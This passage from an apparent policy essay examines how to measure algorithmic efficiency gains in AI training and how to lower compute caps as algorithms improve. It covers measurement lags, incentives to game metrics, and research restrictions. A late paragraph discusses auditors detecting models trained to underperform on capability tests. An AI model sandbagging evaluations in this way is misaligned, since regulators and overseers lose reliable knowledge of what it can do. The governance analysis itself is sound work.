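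The estimate is sensitive to its data and assumptions. With updated data, Epoch AI puts the 95% interval at 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low, and one of the study's authors calls the objection potentially devastating. Training compute also grew steadily over the same years, so the data can't easily separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger runs.

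### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed level

Another method avoids most of the formula. A researcher picks a score, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and plots the compute each model used against its release date. The slope of the line is the rate of progress.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that algorithmic efficiency rose 2- to 5-fold a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models.

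With so few models on each line, the method can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

This method produced the highest estimate that people take seriously. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew such lines for a range of capability levels. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and Scher expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that somebody has already reached. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy methods and train on the leaders' outputs.

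#### Capability indices

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, the basis of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer can find the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models in a few seconds. Two models then get comparable ratings even if nobody gave them the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took.

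Ho and colleagues then separated the contribution of compute, F, from that of better methods, b:

C = k · log F + b

To find k, they used families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family b is constant, so the slope gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. At that rate efficiency doubles about every 4.7 months, close to the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use.

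The weak point in this estimate is k. A lower k means that less of the improvement is due to compute and more to better methods. Only three model families had enough data to estimate k, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Llama 2 alone implies an efficiency gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. Across the three families, the estimates and their error bars run from 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

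### Retraining with old and new methods

Researchers can avoid guesswork about compute by training one model with the old method and one with the new, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Gundlach and colleagues did this with LSTMs and transformers. They extrapolated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the total at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think that better data, other innovations they didn't count or errors in their own scaling curves could account for the gap.

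They didn't vary the data, partly because a model's error at predicting text depends on which text it has to predict. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this problem by grading their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes over six years. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

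A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest that Patel and Han used, would take one H100 about seven hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10,000 H100s a month, and measuring an efficiency gain at that scale would require paying for two runs, one of them using an older method that nobody wants to use any more.

A new method also seems better than it is if nobody has looked hard for good settings for the old one. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent, an older way of adjusting a model's weights, once they processed more than 128 examples at a time. But other researchers have found settings at which the older method comes close to the modern alternative.

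Experimenters can test only methods they know about, so they miss whatever the leading companies keep secret. Counting operations also misses advances such as FlashAttention, which makes training faster on the same chips without reducing the number of operations.

### Why the estimates differ

The table converts each estimate into the time it would take for efficiency to rise tenfold.

| Method | Gain per year | Range | Time for a tenfold gain |
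|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with old and new recipes and data (Patel and Han) | 1.9-fold | not given | 44 months |
| Retraining, extrapolated to large runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 | 37 months |
| Formula fitted to published models (Epoch AI, 2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 25 months |
| Time horizons (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 | 22 months |
| Capability index (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
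| Compute for a fixed level (Scher's overall guess) | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 months |
| Compute for a fixed level (Scher's title) | 60-fold | not given | 7 months |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. The one for Gundlach and colleagues is misleadingly narrow because it only reflects changing the gap between two fitted slopes by 25%. Epoch AI reviewed most of this evidence, and its best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

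Some of the spread is noise, but the methods also measure different things, so even estimates that agree can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three well-known estimates that the compute requirement halves every 6 to 8 months. Two describe training and the third describes running finished models, so their agreement is a coincidence.

Data quality accounts for part of the difference. At 10-fold a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are fairly similar. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Studies of published models include those gains without separating them from others, whereas Gundlach and colleagues leave them out.

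Training a model on another model's outputs, called distillation, can produce an even larger apparent gain. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the model it imitated and took 3% as much compute to train. This apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the compute used to train the original model, and it would disappear under a rule like Aguirre's, which adds that compute to the total. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose distillation.

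Post-training raises some estimates of algorithmic efficiency and is missing from others, depending on what a study measures. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models were equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, which is a model's error at predicting text before any further training, so a measure based on loss shows almost no progress between them. Anthropic's capability index does show a gain, from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). But a capability index can't properly account for the compute behind that gain, because developers publish very little about how much they use for post-training.

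Benchmarks probably make progress look faster than it is. Developers train their models to do well on popular tests, and some test questions leak into the training data. Epoch AI thinks this calls for only a small correction, since models that improve on benchmarks tend to improve at other things too.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Better data wouldn't settle the question completely, because some advances save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Both figures are correct, so no single number describes the transformer's efficiency gain.

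This makes an annual rate hard to interpret. When companies train larger models each year, a formula that contains only the date counts the transformer's growing advantage as new progress. Ho and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that k is the same for all methods, but they say they don't have enough data to test the assumption. At the other extreme, counting only gains that are equally large at every size gives the 9% a year that nearly ended the loop in Tadepalli's calibration.

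Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this matters less if a company measures its progress often. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It can calculate its progress in two ways:

1. It estimates from its 2025 scaling curve that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. Dividing by the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP it used gives a gain of about 3.3-fold.
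2. It trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

The second calculation is the right one for predicting progress on fixed hardware. The first gives a figure that is only somewhat too high, because compute grew just threefold between the two models. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10-fold annual gains inside AI companies come from the first method. If so, they overstate progress on fixed hardware only modestly. That seems right, but no company has published the figures that would confirm the guess. The same reasoning also doesn't apply to studies that compare today's models with methods from ten years ago.

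A regulator can define the efficiency gain as a single number by specifying a reference method and a scale. If a law caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, the useful number is how much less compute current methods need at about that scale than the methods in use when the law took effect. That number may be wrong for small, hidden clusters, where the same advance could save much less.

### Measurement when the result has consequences

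All the methods that rely on existing models need to know how much compute went into them, and the leading companies mostly keep that secret. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. If analysts think a model took three times as much compute as it did, and they compare it with a model from a year earlier whose compute they know, a sixfold efficiency gain looks like a twofold one. A regulator could remove this source of error, the easiest to fix, by requiring companies to disclose the figures.

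#### Late detection

Measurements of public models also lag behind discoveries. In December 2026 Anthropic had three models, from August, September and November, that it had tested but not released.

OpenAI's data suggest that the lag can be much longer. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This may reflect research accumulated over the previous two years rather than a sudden speedup in research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together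 at once. If so, a regulator watching OpenAI's models would have recorded slow progress for two years while the improvements accumulated, and then a burst. Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, so one can't tell from the curve how much of the change came from efficiency.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a capability index would reveal a doubling in the pace of progress. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, their method detected the doubling within two to three months. On average, it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace hadn't changed. They recommend using the method to decide what to investigate, which seems about right. Even three months could be too long in a fast explosion. In the middle case of Forethought's simulation, software efficiency doubles roughly every 11 days at first, so it would double about eight times in three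 months.

An index can also hide trends at individual companies. A November 2026 entry in the pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year later, and have less to do with AI doing research. The best score in the industry comes from whichever company is ahead, so a regulator would need a separate record for each company.

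#### Reasons to score badly

Companies currently want high benchmark scores, so the results tend to overstate how good their models are. If a higher score led to a tighter compute cap, companies would want lower scores.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) replies that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly but still be able to do research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, supports sharing loss data but sees three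 drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to 凤凰网科技, one is that a company could easily make its loss worse without weakening the model.

Understating a model's score on a capability index is harder when customers use the model, since they would notice if it were much better than its official scores. But the models that matter most for automated research may have no customers. A company could also overstate the compute used to train a model, which would make its methods look less efficient, though under a cap on training runs it couldn't claim more than the cap allows.

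Companies could also dispute the choice of benchmarks. In the method Ho and colleagues use, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on the index. That hardly matters in research, but it would if a company's permitted compute depended on the index.

Retraining under supervision looks like the most promising method for a regulator. An auditor could keep a copy of the reference method and data, and have the company train models with both the reference method and its current one at 1%, 3% and 10% of the compute cap. For each method, the three runs together would take 14% as much compute as one run at the cap, and the auditor would have to extrapolate only tenfold, compared with several orders of magnitude in published experiments. The auditor could then give the models the same post-training and test them on tasks the company hasn't seen. The company might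 still hold back its best method, so the auditor would need to compare the code it hands over with the logs of its real training runs, which Dean and Larsen's disclosure system would already require it to keep.

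## Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

If an auditor can measure how much algorithms have improved, a government can lower a compute cap by rule. The permitted compute is the starting cap divided by the measured gain in efficiency:

cap today = starting cap ÷ efficiency gain since the start

Under a fixed cap, the best legal model improves every year as algorithms get better. An *indexed cap* tries to prevent this by falling as algorithms become more efficient. For example, if the cap starts at 10²⁵ FLOP per training run and algorithms become four times as efficient, the cap falls to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the new limit has the same effective compute as a run at the old limit had with the old algorithms, so the resulting model should be about as capable, but cheaper to train and run.

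### Proposals for a falling threshold

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME for a worldwide ceiling on training compute. He wrote that governments should "move it downward over the coming years" to compensate for more efficient algorithms.

Two proposals from autumn 2023 set specific caps. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that a single international facility develop advanced AI and that training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP be banned everywhere else. They would lower the threshold over time, though they conceded that it might stop working once advanced models became small and cheap. Miotti's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, starts with the same cap and has countries review it at least once a year.

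Neither draft contains a formula for lowering the cap, so people would have to agree on each reduction, and they might not. The later proposal by Miotti and colleagues allows runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the 2023 figure, although algorithms had improved in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues returned to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, partly to leave a buffer. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes that the agreement would take one or two years to come into effect. If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match a run of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP using 2025 methods.

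Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's council, initially the US and China, approved it. Either country could therefore restore the higher threshold by withholding approval. If reductions were instead automatic and both countries had to agree to stop one, neither could block a reduction alone.

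Proposals from 2026 focus more on research compute. In June, the blogger felipecalerof suggested a yearly cap on each company's research compute, with a tax that gets steeper as the company approaches the cap (*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*). A separate limit on single training runs would keep a company from using its whole allowance on one model. Regulators could tighten or loosen these limits as evidence came in.

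These caps could also rise, but more slowly than companies' compute would have risen without them. The aim is to spend more time at the capability levels where preparation is most useful, but not to stay at one level indefinitely, because people eventually learn all they can from AI at that level. A company could also earn a larger allowance with an approved safety case.

In August the AI Futures Project suggested that the government adjust the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research based on measured capability, using something like Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If models improved too fast, the government could raise the minimums, leaving less compute for capability research.

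### What a falling cap does to the loop

An indexed limit on single training runs still leaves research almost unrestricted, so the regulator has to keep cutting.

An indexed limit on research compute works differently, because it acts on the feedback loop itself. In the simple growth equation, AI labour is C · A, so under a fixed cap it grows with A. If the cap falls in proportion to efficiency, C is C₀/A, where C₀ is the starting compute. Labour then stays at C₀, and the growth rate of efficiency becomes:

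(dA/dt) / A = δ · C₀^λ · A^(−β)

Growth now slows whenever β is positive, meaning that ideas get harder to find, regardless of the value of r. In this model, a falling cap can therefore stop the acceleration, unlike a fixed one.

To prevent acceleration, the cap on research compute has to shrink by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r) each time efficiency doubles. At r = 1.2 that is a cut of only 11% per doubling, so the cap can fall more slowly than efficiency rises. The table assumes r = 1.2, no duplicated work, and a first doubling that would take a month on fixed chips.

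| Cut in research compute per doubling of efficiency | Research compute left after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 6 months |
| 11% | 31% | 11 months |
| 29% | 3% | 3.5 years |
| 50% (full indexing) | 0.1% | 49 years |

The 11% cut prevents acceleration but adds less than five months of delay, because efficiency still doubles about once a month. Delaying much longer requires far deeper cuts.

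The 49 years is not a literal forecast. The equation describes a single company, and felipecalerof points out that limits on each company don't stop it from learning from rivals and published research. The regulator would also need to index the cap to the efficiency of *running* AI researchers, which may improve at a different rate from training efficiency. On the other hand, the equation leaves out experiments, and each cut to the cap would also reduce how many of them the company could run.

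A cap on a company's whole stock of chips would be hard to lower as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a company allowed 80,000 H100s would have to switch off 72,000 of them within a year, and few investors would pay for chips on those terms. Companies would more easily accept a falling limit on the share of chips used for research, because the other chips could still serve customers.

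### The cost of a late measurement

The analysis so far assumes that the cap falls as soon as algorithms improve. In practice, somebody has to notice the improvement, measure it and change the limit. If that takes six months, the best legal run will exceed the intended limit on effective compute by six months of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that is a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

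An annual review makes the gap larger. Just before each review, the cap is a year old and based on data that are 18 months old.

| Efficiency gain per year | Overshoot with a six-month lag | Overshoot just before an annual review |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 32 |
| 60-fold | 7.7 | 465 |

The overshoot in the first two rows looks manageable with a six-month lag. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, the overshoot is constant, so a regulator who knows the rate can allow for it in advance.

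A software intelligence explosion would break that arrangement. If efficiency rose tenfold every two months, it would rise a thousandfold before a cap with a six-month lag caught up. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets an emergency change stand for 30 days, and even that would be long enough for another threefold gain. Correcting the cap would make new training runs smaller, but it couldn't undo a model that a company trained while the cap was too high.

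The lag grows when companies keep improvements to themselves. If the lag reached two years, as it may have with OpenAI's pretraining research, and algorithms improved tenfold each year, the overshoot would be a factor of 100.

### How low a cap can go

An indexed cap eventually falls to an amount of compute that people can use for training at home. A consumer chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, roughly 1/3,000 of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. The table shows how long each starting cap takes to fall to that level.

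| Starting cap | 3-fold annual progress | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.4 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.3 years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |

After that, a government could keep lowering the cap, but enforcing it would require inspecting ordinary computers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

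Enforcement would get difficult well before then. With low-precision numbers and good utilisation, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. To keep that two-year barrier as the cap falls, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too, reaching a single H100 after two and a half years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or after 14 months if they improve tenfold a year. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that monitoring has to cover more compute each year or cover a great deal from the start.

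These dates could be too early, because many advances save less compute in small runs. Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the gain halves with each tenfold reduction in scale. The cap then has to fall only to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, rather than 10²⁴, to hold effective compute constant. If all progress were like this, a 10²⁵ FLOP cap would take about four and a half years to reach the consumer chip at tenfold annual progress, a year longer than in the table. A regulator should therefore measure efficiency again at each new cap.

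Davidson and Houlden suspect that any useful training needs some minimum amount of compute. An indexed cap could also stop falling if it reached that minimum, but nobody knows whether the minimum is more compute than hobbyists own.

### Margins, schedules and capability tests

The simplest protection against a late or mistaken measurement is to set the cap lower than the formula requires. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a 3.2-fold margin covers a six-month lag. Epoch AI's 80% interval extends to 50-fold a year, which would require a sevenfold margin. At tenfold progress, that larger margin would bring the cap down to the level of a consumer chip about ten months sooner, and it would block more harmless work in the meantime. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

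A single algorithmic advance could also use up the whole sevenfold margin at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at threefold a year.

A government could instead announce a schedule in advance. If the cap falls tenfold every year regardless of what anyone measures, there is no lag, and companies gain nothing by hiding their progress. But errors accumulate. After three years, the cap would be 37 times too low if actual progress had been threefold a year, and 216 times too high if it had been 60-fold.

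The two methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. The cap could follow the schedule by default and fall further whenever measurements showed faster progress. felipecalerof suggests two similar mechanisms for research compute. Limits could tighten or loosen along a forecast path unless officials overrode them, or circuit-breakers could trip automatically at set thresholds. Either would save the weeks or months that officials might spend deciding what to do.

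A rule that lowers the cap automatically still needs a sensible trigger. Ho and colleagues estimate efficiency gains partly by grouping models by capability and identifying those that took less compute to train than any earlier model in their group. If a law used that method directly, a single such model could abruptly lower everyone's cap, even if its developer had understated the compute or distilled it from a larger model. An auditor should probably have to confirm the efficiency gain before the cap changes.

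Regulators could also adjust the cap based on models' capabilities instead of algorithmic efficiency, as the AI Futures Project proposes. They wouldn't have to know how much compute went into each model, and they would catch gains from post-training and better use of inference. But capability tests come after the training run, so MIRI prefers compute thresholds, which inspectors can enforce before a dangerous model exists.

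Capability tests therefore suit a research-share cap better than a ceiling on training runs. If a new model turns out somewhat better than expected, the government can allow less compute for work on the next one. The cut may have to be large, though. In the surveys behind the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduced research effort only 2.5-fold. At that rate, halving research effort would take a nearly sixfold cut.

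The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect whether a company had made its models underperform on the tests. Auditors would fine-tune the models on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and have AI systems check whether the company had trained its models to hold back. This seems plausible for a company that gives auditors full access, but these methods are of little use against a secret project.

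### Restricting research on algorithms

All of these methods lower the cap to keep up with algorithmic progress. A government could also try to slow that progress, and even partial success would help. If restrictions reduced it from tenfold to twofold a year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would take almost 12 years to fall to the level of a consumer chip, instead of three and a half. If the cap were lowered six months late, algorithms would have become only 1.4 times as efficient in the meantime.

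A compute cap alone probably can't stop algorithmic progress, since Barnett found that about half of the catalogued innovations would have been possible under very strict caps. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Inspectors can repair a subverted monitoring system, but they can't undo the discovery of a training method.

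Scher and colleagues describe an agreement that would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered clusters and on more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

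The ban on research into better algorithms would be enforced partly through the training runs that remain legal. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code before the run started. A new algorithm would therefore be hard to use openly even if someone discovered it. Tests of the resulting models would also show whether algorithms were improving in spite of the ban, so the technical body would know when to lower the thresholds. The ban doesn't cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so some progress would continue legally.

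Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to find secret research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so a government that recruited many of them for a hidden project might attract attention. But Barnett argues that researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and that a state that bars inspectors from its military data centres would probably bar them from a classified research programme too.

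The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by treating certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Whether that is constitutional remains unresolved. AI research also has far more commercial uses than bomb design. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but accept it because they think the alternative may be human extinction. Someone who puts that risk much lower could reasonably decide that the ban's harms outweigh its benefits.

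felipecalerof expects direct restrictions on what companies, start-ups and academics may study to be very costly, and would limit research compute instead. This avoids having officials judge which ideas are dangerous, and it slows discoveries that take large experiments. It does much less about discoveries that take almost no compute. For those, a government that wants a long delay seems to have no good substitute for restricting the research itself.

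Such restrictions work best while people do the research. Unlike human researchers, AI systems don't move abroad or give interviews, and Barnett expects restrictions aimed at people to be far less effective once AI can automate the work. To police the research that AI already does at companies such as Anthropic, inspectors would have to monitor what the models do when they run, which is much harder than checking a list of approved training methods.
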